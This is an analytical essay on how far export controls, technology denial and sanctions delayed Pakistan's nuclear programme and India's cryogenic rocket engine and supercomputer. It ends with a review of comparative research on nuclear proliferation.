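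Neither refusal started the enrichment programme. The Nuclear Museum describes Kahuta as a "second path" to the bomb, run largely apart from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for plutonium. Bhutto may have wanted a second path because he expected to lose the first, since the United States was already lobbying against the French sale. When the plutonium route closed, Kahuta became the main programme. A state with only one route would have lost several years starting another.

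*Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019) traces back to 1960 an effort by the United States, the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany to keep centrifuge technology secret. Khan, an employee with access to the plans, defeated that effort, so later measures had to work against a country that already had them. Dutch officials suspected Khan of spying in 1975, and some historians think that was the best opportunity to stop Pakistan's programme.

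American intelligence also focused on the wrong route, assuming from 1974 to 1978 that Pakistan would use plutonium. In a study of April 1978, the CIA did not consider enrichment and concluded that even a crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". According to Khan, Kahuta's engineers enriched their first uranium that same month.

### Controls that followed the purchases

The NSG's "trigger list" named the goods that members could export only under safeguards. It covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use, but a centrifuge plant also needs industrial goods with many other uses, and Pakistan could buy these legally. In 1978 the British government discovered that Pakistani buyers were ordering inverters, a type of electrical power supply, from the British operations of the American firm Emerson Electric. Britain restricted inverter exports, but too late to stop at least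 one shipment, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own copies.

In November 1978 Britain asked other suppliers to control inverters too, and the United States formally asked 12 governments to keep sensitive technology from Pakistan. The governments replied politely but followed up unevenly. Sweden worried about how to control goods that were not on the list. A West German diplomat said his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made many purchases there. When the American envoy Gerard Smith visited European capitals a year later, he found "little enthusiasm" for a harder line.

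By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 demarches, usually about a particular sale. Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that they had stopped some centrifuge components from France and Switzerland, though 1,000 of the French parts had already gone through. He wrote that one aim was to force Pakistan to make things itself, which would delay it because it lacked engineers and managers. Domestic manufacture was therefore an intended means of delay in this campaign, though it is often treated as an unwanted side effect of denial.

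Williamson thought the demarches had worked relatively well, and better against enrichment than against reprocessing. The usual verdict on Pakistan is that denial worked better against reprocessing. Both can be right if he was counting only the effects of the demarches, since France had cancelled the big reprocessing plant before they began. His assessment may be too favourable, because his agency helped to run the campaign and a count of blocked shipments doesn't show how quickly Pakistan replaced the goods.

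Khan gives Pakistan's version in *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*. He writes that his laboratory switched to making its own equipment, including sophisticated electronics, when Western countries embargoed "even the most harmless items", and he calls the result an indigenous Pakistani effort. His account is partly true, because the stolen plans were incomplete and his engineers had to solve several problems that the Dutch had already solved.

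But Pakistan kept buying abroad long afterwards. German officials seized centrifuge parts bound for Pakistan in 1994, and British customs stopped 20 tons of material, including high-grade aluminium, in July 1999. Five months before the British seizure, the chairman of the atomic energy commission had declared the programme self-reliant in enriched uranium, heavy water and spare parts. In 2000, American, French and Pakistani officials said that the plant supplying Khushab's heavy water had been smuggled in. In 2005 the commission sought Rs 2.5 billion for new laboratories to counter what it called very serious problems from foreign embargoes. Measured by foreign content, a standard India's reactor builders had met by 2002, Pakistan's indigenization was much less complete than Khan claimed.

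### When Pakistan could have built a weapon

The published dates disagree, and NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011) warns that it could not resolve many of the conflicts. Khan gives the earliest dates. The other evidence comes from Pakistani leaders, who had reasons to admit little, and from intelligence reports that reached the press. MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986), a Middle East magazine article, records Zia's first public confirmation of enrichment. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute in Washington, estimates when Pakistan had enough material for a bomb.

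| Step | Khan's date | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First enrichment | April 1978 | Zia confirmed low-level enrichment in February 1984 (MERIP) |
| Weapon-grade uranium | Early 1983 | A US Defense Intelligence Agency report described it in 1986 (Wisconsin Project) |
| Enough for one weapon | | Mid-1980s (Carnegie Endowment) |
| Device ready to test | Mid-1984 | The foreign minister said in 1992 that Pakistan had the components for at least one (Wisconsin Project) |
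| First tests | May 1998 | May 1998 |

The right-hand column mostly shows when somebody confirmed a step, which could be years after Pakistan took it. Khan's dates, by contrast, are probably too early, because he was competing with the atomic energy commission for credit and exaggerated elsewhere. He claimed that the largest bomb of 1998 had a yield of 30 to 35 kilotons, whereas American scientists' readings of the first explosion implied 8 to 17. The true dates for weapon-grade uranium are probably between 1983 and 1986.

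An American forecast from January 1979 provides a baseline for estimating any delay to Pakistan's program. Analysts who already knew about the purchasing network predicted that Pakistan could test a uranium weapon by 1983, though they thought 1984 "more likely". If Khan is right that a device was ready in mid-1984, Pakistan was on schedule despite some 300 demarches. If weapon-grade uranium came only in 1986, it was about two years late. The analysts may have already allowed for some export controls, which would mean the controls delayed Pakistan by more than this comparison suggests. But they also judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology already, and that controls could only "marginally complicate" its work.

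Pakistan's leaders chose to wait 14 years between Khan's device and the 1998 tests, so dating the Pakistani bomb from 1998 would wrongly attribute that delay to export controls. Khan says that Zia's advisers decided against a test because the United States was supplying Pakistan with weapons and money. Pakistan eventually tested within weeks of India.

### What China supplied

China was outside the NSG and shared Pakistan's hostility to India. Smith and Warrick's report for the Washington Post, *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*, cites Khan's written accounts of a Pakistani military aircraft leaving western China in 1982 with enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs. Khan said China also supplied the blueprint of a simple weapon it had already tested. American officials told the reporters they had known about the transfer for decades. China has always denied giving such help,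 and Pakistan's foreign ministry called the report "baseless" (Democracy Now!, *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties*, 2009).

If Khan's account is accurate, Pakistan had the material for a weapon before its own plant had produced any. But the Chinese uranium may have served mainly as a backup. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), a blog post that draws on Khan's accounts, dates the delivery to 1981 and says that Pakistan kept the uranium in storage until 1985, by which time it could enrich its own. The blueprint probably saved more time than the uranium did. Khan's uranium dates are therefore hard to reconcile with his claim to an indigenous effort, because the centrifuges were a partly domestic achievement but the weapon that used their uranium owed a good deal to China.

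China and Pakistan helped each other. Khan met senior Chinese nuclear officials in Beijing in 1976, and according to the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong. In return for this help, which drew on know-how stolen from Europe, China supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

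American officials misjudged China's willingness to help Pakistan. In August 1978 the State Department found Beijing's assurance that it would not help with reprocessing "credible", and in November the department wrote that it did not believe China would help Pakistan acquire a nuclear capability. But Chinese assistance continued for two decades. China secretly sold magnets for the enrichment programme in the 1990s, built a power reactor at Chashma that began operating in 2000, and assisted with Khushab. Chinese help reopened the plutonium route some 20 years after France had closed it.

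Nobody knows how far Pakistan would have got without China's help. Pakistan would probably still have managed to enrich uranium, since Kahuta's plans and most of its early parts came from Europe. Designing a weapon would have taken longer, and the Khushab reactor might have come much later or not at all.

### Sanctions, and their suspension

Alongside export controls, the United States tried to make the programme expensive by cutting aid. The Glenn amendment required Washington to cut off aid to countries that imported reprocessing technology, and the Symington amendment did the same for unsafeguarded enrichment. In September 1977 the Carter administration quietly stopped new development aid over the French reprocessing plant. After France cancelled the plant, Washington prepared to resume aid and told Pakistan so on October 2, 1978. That week, Joseph Nye of the State Department briefed Senator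 John Glenn on signs that Pakistan was acquiring centrifuges.

The evidence became too strong to ignore, and in April 1979 the United States announced that it had suspended aid under the Symington amendment. Officials agreed to do no more than the law required. They halted new commitments but kept paying out money already committed. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Pakistan became the main base for the resistance, and Carter offered it $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts".

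The Reagan administration gave Pakistan more economic and military aid while Pakistan continued to enrich uranium. In July 1982, the administration sent former CIA deputy director Vernon Walters to confront Zia in secret about a new round of clandestine purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Reagan later set a 5% limit on enrichment in a letter to Zia, which Burr (2015) published in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. By Khan's account, Pakistan had already passed that limit. Burr's documents also include an arms control official's allegation that the State Department may have influenced the outcome of a Pakistani's smuggling trial for fear of upsetting relations. If so, the Afghan war weakened the enforcement of export controls as well as the sanctions.

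Congress passed the Pressler amendment in 1985. It allowed aid to continue only if the United States could certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify this and suspended military aid. By then Kahuta had been producing weapon-grade uranium for at least four years.

Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* that American sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States (summarised in a review symposium by Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Neither condition held firmly in Pakistan, which may explain why these sanctions failed. Washington had lifted one cut-off after a year and abandoned another within months, and the development aid ready for approval in October 1978 came to only $37 million. State Department officials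 conceded that more aid would still not give them "decisive leverage".

### How much time Pakistan lost

Technology denial probably delayed Pakistan's plutonium program by a decade or more. It delayed the uranium program by anywhere from almost no time to two or three years, depending on whose dates one believes and how much interference the 1979 forecast already assumed. The controls on enrichment came after Pakistan had the plans and many of the parts, whereas France refused before it had delivered a usable plutonium plant.

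The suspension of sanctions makes the uranium estimate less certain. Denial was arguably never tried properly, since the United States, the most powerful state refusing to supply the technology, was paying Pakistan throughout the years when Kahuta reached weapon-grade enrichment. But American officials were pessimistic even before the Soviet invasion. In March 1979 the ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, wrote that no outside pressure would persuade Pakistan to stop and that suppliers' controls could only "buy time". Sustained sanctions might have slowed Kahuta's expansion more than they would have delayed its first success.

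The effect on quantity is even harder to estimate, because Pakistan kept expanding production by both routes. FAS estimates that Kahuta had about 3,000 centrifuges by the early 1990s. Khan had meanwhile begun selling surplus centrifuge parts to other states through the same channels he had used to import them. Pakistan reportedly started building a second Khushab reactor between 2000 and 2002 and a third in 2006. One estimate was that it had 70 to 90 nuclear weapons in 2009, and the Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate of about 170.

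## India's rocket engines and supercomputers

In the 1980s and early 1990s, India tried to buy a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon and a rocket engine to launch communications satellites. The United States feared that the computer could help India design nuclear weapons and that the engine technology could help it build long-range missiles. It refused to sell the computer India wanted and pressed Russia not to transfer the engine technology. India built its own supercomputer in three years but took two decades to fly its own engine.

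### The engine deal

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. This combination gives more thrust per kilogram than other common propellants, but hydrogen stays liquid only below −253°C and oxygen below −183°C. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed such an engine for the top stage of its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), which was to put communications satellites of two tonnes or more into high orbit. Its smaller rocket, the PSLV, could not lift them that high.

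According to Frontline, a French company offered ISRO its cryogenic engine technology in the mid-1970s for Rs 1 crore, but ISRO declined so that its staff could concentrate on a different French engine. A study team recommended an Indian design in 1983, but the first money for it came only in 1986. ISRO then decided to import the technology, because it estimated that developing an engine from scratch would take 15 years, compared with six for an imported design. Talks with Japan and the United States failed. France now wanted Rs 1,000 crore, which India's Finance Ministry refused to pay.

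In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, agreed to supply two finished stages, and the technology to make more, for Rs 235 crore. ISRO planned to fly the first GSLV in 1995–96.

The deal conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose guidelines set a strong presumption against exporting rocket engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds or more. The Russian engine produced about 73.5 kilonewtons of thrust over a 720-second flight, a total impulse of roughly 53,000 kilonewton-seconds, nearly 50 times the limit. No country uses cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles, but the United States was mainly concerned about the know-how that came with them, such as how to integrate rocket stages.

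In November 1990 the United States had amended its law to require sanctions for such sales. S. Chandrashekhar, then at ISRO's headquarters, expected sanctions and doubted that the weakened Soviet Union could withstand American pressure, but "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me," he recalled in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

### What Russia withdrew and what it still sold

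The United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos on May 6, 1992. The US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) announced two-year bans on licensed American exports to them, imports from them and government contracts with them. Russia, which had inherited the contract, resisted American pressure for another year.

Washington also offered Russia $400 million of work on the International Space Station and permission to launch nine commercial satellites. The India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports that Yuri Koptev, Russia's space chief, told parliament that American goodwill was worth about $600 million and the Indian deal $350 million. He added that cancelling the deal would remove a potential competitor from the launch market. Frontline's figure for the Indian contract is only $128 million, which would have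 made the choice easier still.

On July 16, 1993, Russia told India's ambassador that Glavkosmos could not transfer the technology, and invoked a clause on unforeseen circumstances. Russia was still willing to sell finished hardware, and under the revised contract India received seven flight-worthy stages and two mock-ups for ground tests, but no right to the know-how.

Some of the know-how had already reached India. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* quotes a Glavkosmos official who claimed that the company had transferred about 80% of the know-how and that India was "ready to produce". An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest. ISRO's later difficulties fit the diplomat's account better.

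### Copying the engine

In 1993 ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, predicted that an Indian version would be ready by 1997. His engineers privately expected it to take ten years, according to The Hindu. The government approved the project in April 1994.

ISRO had been designing its own 12-tonne-thrust engine, but largely gave it up to copy the Russian one. The Russian design was harder to build. It burns some of the hydrogen first, uses the hot gas to drive the fuel pumps, and then feeds that gas into the main chamber to finish burning. ISRO's own design used a simpler cycle, in which engineers can develop and test the main parts separately.

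To copy the Russian engine, ISRO had to learn vacuum brazing, a method of joining metal needed for the thrust chamber. It also had to build a pump that moves up to 18 kg of propellant a second, with gas at more than 500°C at one end and freezing liquid at the other. The project still depended on foreign suppliers. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) reports that ISRO imported the brazing equipment, bought special materials from Russia until Indian firms could make them, and hired the German firm Linde to build a liquid hydrogen plant.

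In February 2000 the first engine caught fire 13.7 seconds into a ground test. A successful test followed in February 2002, and the complete stage ran for its full flight time in November 2007. On its first flight, on April 15, 2010, a fuel pump stopped shortly after ignition and ISRO lost the satellite. The stage first worked in flight on January 5, 2014, but on a later flight a leaking valve lowered the pressure in the hydrogen tank, and the same type of pump failed again, as ISRO's *GSLV-F10/EOS-03 Mission Failure* explains.

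### How long the refusal delayed the engine

An Indian-built engine first flew successfully 20 and a half years after Russia withdrew the technology in 1993. The delay was shorter than that, because India could not have flown its own engine then even if Russia had kept to the contract. ISRO had expected the imported technology to be ready in six years, or by early 1997, so the engine was 17 years late.

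Even 17 years is probably too high, because it assumes that ISRO would have met its schedule. The GSLV first flew in April 2001, about five years late, even though it used finished Russian stages. Denial caused some of those five years, since Russia had to renegotiate the contract and then delivered late. If an Indian-built engine had slipped as much, it would have flown around 2002, which puts the delay at about 12 years. A range of 12 to 17 years is reasonable, though it rests on ISRO's own forecasts.

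The project took 16 years from approval to first flight, about as long as ISRO had expected to need if it started from scratch. Russian drawings and finished stages therefore seem to have saved ISRO little time, perhaps because it chose to copy such a difficult design. Frontline questions whether turning to Russia was the best choice. ISRO returned to the simpler cycle for its next cryogenic engine, the larger CE-20, which first flew in June 2017.

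### What India launched meanwhile

ISRO flew six of the seven Russian stages between 2001 and 2010. Frontline counts two of these flights as successes, while Deccan Herald's *GSLV chronology* (2014) counts four. They disagree about the first flight, on which the Russian engine underperformed, and a 2007 flight that the government called a partial success in the Lok Sabha's *Review of GSLV Programme* (2012). Frontline blames two of the four failures it counts on strap-on motors that ISRO had built itself, so better access to Russian technology would not have prevented them. The Russian stages were also heavier and less efficient than ISRO had planned for. The first GSLV carried a satellite of about 1.5 tonnes instead of 2.5.

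India paid foreign companies to launch most of its large communications satellites. IBEF's *11 Indian and 13 foreign satellites launched* puts three foreign launches from 2012 onward at Rs 407 to 485 crore each, and the GSLV flight of January 2014 at Rs 173 crore. The prices are not directly comparable because the foreign rockets could carry heavier satellites. But each foreign launch cost more than ISRO had spent on developing the engine by 2010, which SpaceNews put at Rs 330 crore. Besides delaying India, the refusal therefore cost it more in launch fees than in engineering.

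While the rocket that needed the denied technology was late, smaller satellites still flew on the PSLV, which also launched India's Mars orbiter in 2013. The Takshashila Institution argues that the MTCR drove India to develop its low-cost launchers, but the PSLV is a poor example. The government approved it in 1982, five years before the MTCR existed, and its second stage uses an engine derived from French technology that France helped India obtain.

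### The Cray that India bought

Records from the time show that India wanted a Cray X-MP/24 supercomputer and that the United States sold it a smaller model. Popular accounts of India's supercomputers often begin instead with an outright American refusal. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998), for example, says the United States would not sell India a Cray Y-MP, a different model from the one India wanted.

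India sought the X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer made by Cray Research of Minnesota. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock before negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The two governments signed in October 1987, after India had settled for the single-processor X-MP/14. The following month, a minister told the upper house of Parliament that Washington would release the X-MP/14, which he said met India's needs and used the same type of processor as the X-MP/24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987).

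India's weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, inaugurated its Cray supercomputer on March 25, 1989. ThePrint describes high fences, armed guards and a rule that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. Washington worried about both Indian weapons and leaks to the Soviet Union. When Indian aeronautical engineers wanted to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft, they were turned away, according to a press report reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). India's nuclear, space and defence laboratories therefore still lacked a supercomputer.

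### PARAM

India decided to build its own supercomputer in 1987. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* attributes the decision to delays in getting the Cray and to confidence in Indian engineers. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) started work in August 1988 with Rs 37.5 crore and three years to reach a peak speed of one gigaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations a second.

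C-DAC linked many processors that each worked on part of a problem, whereas a Cray had a few much faster ones. It had a 64-processor prototype in 1990 and finished the 256-processor PARAM 8000 in August 1991, on time and within budget. The processors were transputers, chips that the British company Inmos designed to work in groups. C-DAC developed the rest of the system, and Patnaik says "only the chips were imported".

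The table compares PARAM with the two Cray models. The Cray speeds are estimates based on a four-processor X-MP at an American research centre. That machine peaked at 941 megaflops (million operations a second), according to NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP*.

| Machine | Processors | Peak speed (megaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/14, sold to India | 1 | about 235 |
| Cray X-MP/24, refused | 2 | about 470 |
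| PARAM 8000 | 256 | about 1,000 |

PARAM's theoretical peak speed was twice that of the machine Washington had refused India, but it reached only 100 to 200 megaflops in real applications. Crays also ran below their peak, so PARAM was probably comparable to the X-MP/14 on work that suited PARAM's design. That included fluid dynamics, structural engineering and chemistry, where a program can divide a large calculation into many similar pieces. A calculation that could not be divided had to run on a single transputer, which was about 55 times slower than a Cray processor. Users also needed a lot of help to adapt existing programs.

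India had wanted the Cray X-MP for weather forecasting, which was a harder test. A rival Indian machine called Flosolver ran the forecasting program on four processors and took longer than the Cray. Its builder told Down To Earth, in *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice*, that eight processors would match the Cray for Rs 5 million instead of Rs 200 million. By then the X-MP was an old design, and Cray had better machines.

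The first PARAM also cost more to develop than an advanced Cray cost to buy. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts its development at Rs 37 crore and 300 person-years of work, when an advanced Cray cost as much as Rs 30 crore. C-DAC could spread that cost over later sales, and had sold 30 machines by the mid-1990s.

By early 1992 C-DAC considered the transputer too weak and switched to a processor from the American company Intel. Sixteen of the new chips had about the same working speed as 256 transputers. C-DAC had indigenized the system, but most of this improvement came from the imported processor.

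C-DAC next aimed to reach a teraflops, a thousand times its first target, by 1998. The PARAM 10000 of that year reached a tenth of a teraflops. Cray had meanwhile returned to the Indian market. Feldman (2018) reports in *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers* that India's two fastest machines were Crays, one at the weather centre that had received the X-MP in 1989. In late 2022 the fastest PARAM ranked 163rd in the world.

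### Why the computer came sooner

Engineers can combine many weak processors into a fast computer, with some loss of speed, but combining inefficient rocket engines doesn't make them more efficient. Two engines burn twice as much propellant as one, and the rocket has to lift the extra weight. ISRO therefore needed one very good engine in which every part worked, and the failure of a single pump ruined the 2010 flight. C-DAC could start with 64 processors, prove that they worked together, and add more. Huawei now builds AI computers the same way, by clustering many weaker chips.

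The United States and Russia also withheld different things. The United States refused to sell India a finished computer, but C-DAC could still buy processors from Britain and later from the United States. Without them, C-DAC would have had to design and manufacture its own, and it could hardly have finished its supercomputer in three years. Russia sold India finished engines but withheld the know-how to make them. Those engines let the GSLV fly in 2001, but they probably also made developing an Indian engine less urgent.

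C-DAC also had an easier target than ISRO. It could reach the peak speed it had promised by adding processors, and users could still work with a machine that ran well below that speed in practice. ISRO had to match the performance of an existing engine before its own could put any satellite into orbit.

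## What comparisons of many nuclear programmes show

India and Pakistan are among the states that have tried to build nuclear weapons. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counts 17 that had launched dedicated projects. One state's history rarely shows whether it lost time because suppliers refused to help, because it ran its project badly or because its leaders were in no hurry. Comparing many states can help separate these causes, but there are few cases, and the states that received help differed in other ways from those that didn't.

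Gartzke and Kroenig point out that governments restrict technology, impose sanctions and bomb nuclear sites to stop weapons spreading, yet there is "little systematic evidence" that nuclear policies have much effect. Researchers who have looked for that evidence often seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure different outcomes. Some study whether a state gets a bomb or how long it takes, while others study whether it could build one without imports or whether it starts a weapons programme at all.

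### What foreign help adds

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studies the opposite of denial, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. A state receives this assistance when another state helps it design or build a nuclear weapon, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Help with research reactors, power reactors, missiles, uranium mining or scientific exchanges does not count.

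Kroenig's main analysis covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance and nine acquired nuclear weapons, but only China, Israel and Pakistan did both. Kroenig used these data to estimate the hazard, or the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. After allowing for income, industry, rivalries, alliances and politics, he found that assistance multiplied the hazard by about eight (an increase of 711%). Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, it multiplied the hazard by about 4.4 (an increase of 338%).

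The figure for countries with programmes is the better guide to the effect of denial, because a refusal matters little to a state that doesn't want a bomb. Both figures are imprecise, with Kroenig's standard errors implying 95% ranges of roughly 2 to 28 times for all countries and from just above 1 to 17 times for those with programmes.

Domestic industry had a larger effect than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 MW of electricity had about 31 times the hazard of a similar country below that threshold. The threshold is a crude measure of industry, but the result suggests that denying a country technology becomes less effective as that country industrialises.

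Kroenig's result could be biased because suppliers choose whom to help. He found in earlier work that they tend to help states that share an enemy with them, and such states might have built a bomb anyway. To address this, he compared recipients with unaided countries that were similar in income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. The estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But this method, called matching, can only balance characteristics that a researcher has measured. Kroenig has no measure of how badly a leader wanted a bomb or how good the country's scientists were, and a supplier might have known both.

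The result also depends on a few debatable classifications. Kroenig counts India as an unaided success, although its plutonium came from a Canadian reactor. He counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974, when French help began, although France later cancelled its main plant. He lists Egypt as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing in 1980, yet writes that its programme stalled because suppliers kept refusing it. The finding held when he dropped China, Israel or Pakistan in turn, but each test still rested on only two aided successes.

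This evidence is also only indirectly about denial. Kroenig compares states that received help with all those that did not, most of which never asked for any. His study is good evidence that help makes a bomb more likely, but it doesn't measure how many years a state loses when a supplier turns it down. Even with help, nine of the twelve recipients had no nuclear weapons by 2000.

### Centrifuges without imports

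Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology can no longer stop a state from enriching uranium. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former science adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

Most of the countries in the study acquired centrifuges with modest resources. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, puts the number at 14 and says that many or most of today's developing countries could match the technical and human resources they used. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, of 13 countries out of twenty that built enrichment plants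 without outside help. The two counts need not conflict, since a country can use modest resources and still have some foreign help.

Kemp argues that the requirements of the basic centrifuge have not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary manufacturing has improved almost everywhere. Tools that only a few advanced countries had in the 1950s are now common, and much of the necessary information is public. A state can therefore build a simple centrifuge without buying anything on an export control list. A small enrichment plant is also hard to detect, so other governments may not know of a programme to obstruct. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a barrier but that it "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". He cites formerly secret American and British government studies as evidence.

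But a technology within a state's reach may still take it a long time to master. Pakistan worked from stolen European centrifuge plans, and Iran, Libya and North Korea then obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan. These states probably went to such trouble and risk to save time, in which case a successful refusal would have delayed them. Even with foreign technology, Iran worked for 25 years before it began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20%, which is still below weapons grade.

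Kemp's sample may also make centrifuges look easier to develop than they are. It includes only countries that pursued them, so it leaves out any that considered the difficulties and never tried. Some countries that developed the technology independently, such as Italy and Sweden, had far more industry than a typical developing country, even if they used little of it for centrifuges.

Kemp thinks controls have some use. Jenkins reports his view that they force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time solving the problems that follow. Kemp also thinks that controls can hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, which fits Pakistan's much longer wait for plutonium. But he denies that a control that delays a determined state can prevent it from succeeding.

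### Slow programmes and bad management

If the technology has become easier, nuclear weapons projects should have become faster. Hymans shows that they became slower and failed more often.

| | Projects started before 1970 | Projects started since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | 10 |
| Succeeded by 2012 | 7 | 3 |
| Average time taken by the successful ones | about 7 years | about 17 years |

Iran's project was still undecided when he wrote. Even with so few cases, a difference this large in the success rate would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. But the count depends on what qualifies as a dedicated project. In *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, Hibbs (2013) recounts how Argentina's president Juan Perón wanted a bomb after the Second World War and entrusted the work to an Austrian fraudster. If that failure were counted, the success rate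 before 1970 would no longer be perfect.

Hymans blames the slowdown mostly on management. Most of the early projects were in developed countries with professional bureaucracies that gave scientists some independence. Later projects were mainly in countries where rulers interfered in technical work and tried to drive scientists with threats and rewards. Hymans accepts that export controls contributed to the slowdown, but he argues that controls and inspections became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after it began.

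Iraq is his main example. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear project in the 1980s and had rival teams repeat one another's work. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how soon the first machine could run. Obeidi expected to need two years but was afraid to say so, so he promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor, the part that spins, cracked on its first test. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

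Iraq also had to buy secretly abroad, so its failure does not isolate the effect of bad management. Libya is a better test because denial largely failed to stop it from getting equipment. It bought everything that A. Q. Khan's network offered but could not make the equipment work. When IAEA inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its project in 2003, they found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

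China is a harder case for Hymans, who argues that its programme succeeded because capable managers protected the scientists from Mao Zedong. But the Soviet Union supplied key parts for China's enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960 and trained its technicians, so Kroenig counts China as evidence that foreign help matters. One success isn't enough to determine whether the managers or the Soviet help mattered more.

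Management and denial probably affect each other. When a supplier refuses a part, a well-run team may find a substitute in months, while a badly run one may blame its own members and start again. Kemp, who otherwise doubts that controls work, argues that barriers to technology made internal weaknesses worse in Libya and possibly Iraq. It would therefore be wrong to split the ten extra years in Hymans's averages between management and denial.

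### What can happen during a delay

A delay to a nuclear programme matters more if the state abandons the programme before the delay ends. Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019), an article in *Security Studies*, deals with such secondary effects of supply controls. Leaders usually decide repeatedly whether to speed up, slow down or abandon a bomb project, rather than deciding once to build a bomb and rushing to finish it. A longer project gives them more of these decisions to make, and in the meantime a government may fall or a rival may become less threatening.

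The longer a project takes, the more likely its leaders are to abandon it, even if the chance in any one year is small. Suppose that chance is 5% a year. About 70 of 100 projects would be completed if they took seven years, but only about 42 if they took 17. In this example, controls that delayed the work by ten years would have prevented about 28 states from getting a bomb, even though all of them could still have built one.

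Disappointment may also make leaders more likely to abandon a nuclear project in any given year. Hymans argues that leaders lose interest when a project goes badly, and that some analysts mistake this loss of interest for the cause of the project's problems. If he is right, controls that cause repeated failures can weaken a leader's commitment as well as delay the project.

The record partly supports this idea. Argentina and Brazil joined the non-proliferation regime after suppliers' refusals had probably slowed their programmes, and Libya gave up after decades of failure. Jenkins, writing in 2014, counted nine members of the NPT that were known or suspected to have secretly broken its rules. He says all but Iraq and Syria had stopped well short of a weapon, by choice or under persuasion. But Pakistan's rivalry with India lasted longer than any delay its suppliers could impose. It is also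 hard to know whether the leaders who gave up would have done so just as soon if their projects had been going well.

### States that never start

Sanctions punish a state for its programme, while technology denial withholds what the programme needs. Governments often use both. Research on sanctions has shown that a threat that works perfectly leaves no programme to observe, and this problem also affects any judgement of denial.

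Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that a selection effect has hidden most of what American sanctions achieved. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. States that depended heavily on the United States for trade and protection expected to lose a great deal, so they never started nuclear programmes. Only insulated, inward-looking governments did, and they were the least likely to give in. Sanctions since then have therefore failed to halt programmes already under way.

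The visible record can be misleading. Suppose that four states start weapons programmes, the United States imposes sanctions on all four, and one stops. The table gives two explanations of why only four states started programmes.

| | The threat deterred many states | The threat deterred nobody |
|---|---|---|
| States that would have started without a threat | 20 | 4 |
| States that the threat deterred | 16 | 0 |
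| States that started and faced sanctions | 4 | 4 |
| States that then stopped | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate among imposed sanctions | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all potential programmes prevented or stopped | 85% | 25% |

A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a 25% success rate in both cases. The real rate depends on what the other 16 states would have done without the threat of sanctions, and it is hard to distinguish a state that never wanted a bomb from one that was deterred from starting.

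Miller gets around this problem by looking at which states started programmes and when. If he is right, states that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start one after the threat became credible, while states with little to lose should have changed less. He finds support for this in data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and in the histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

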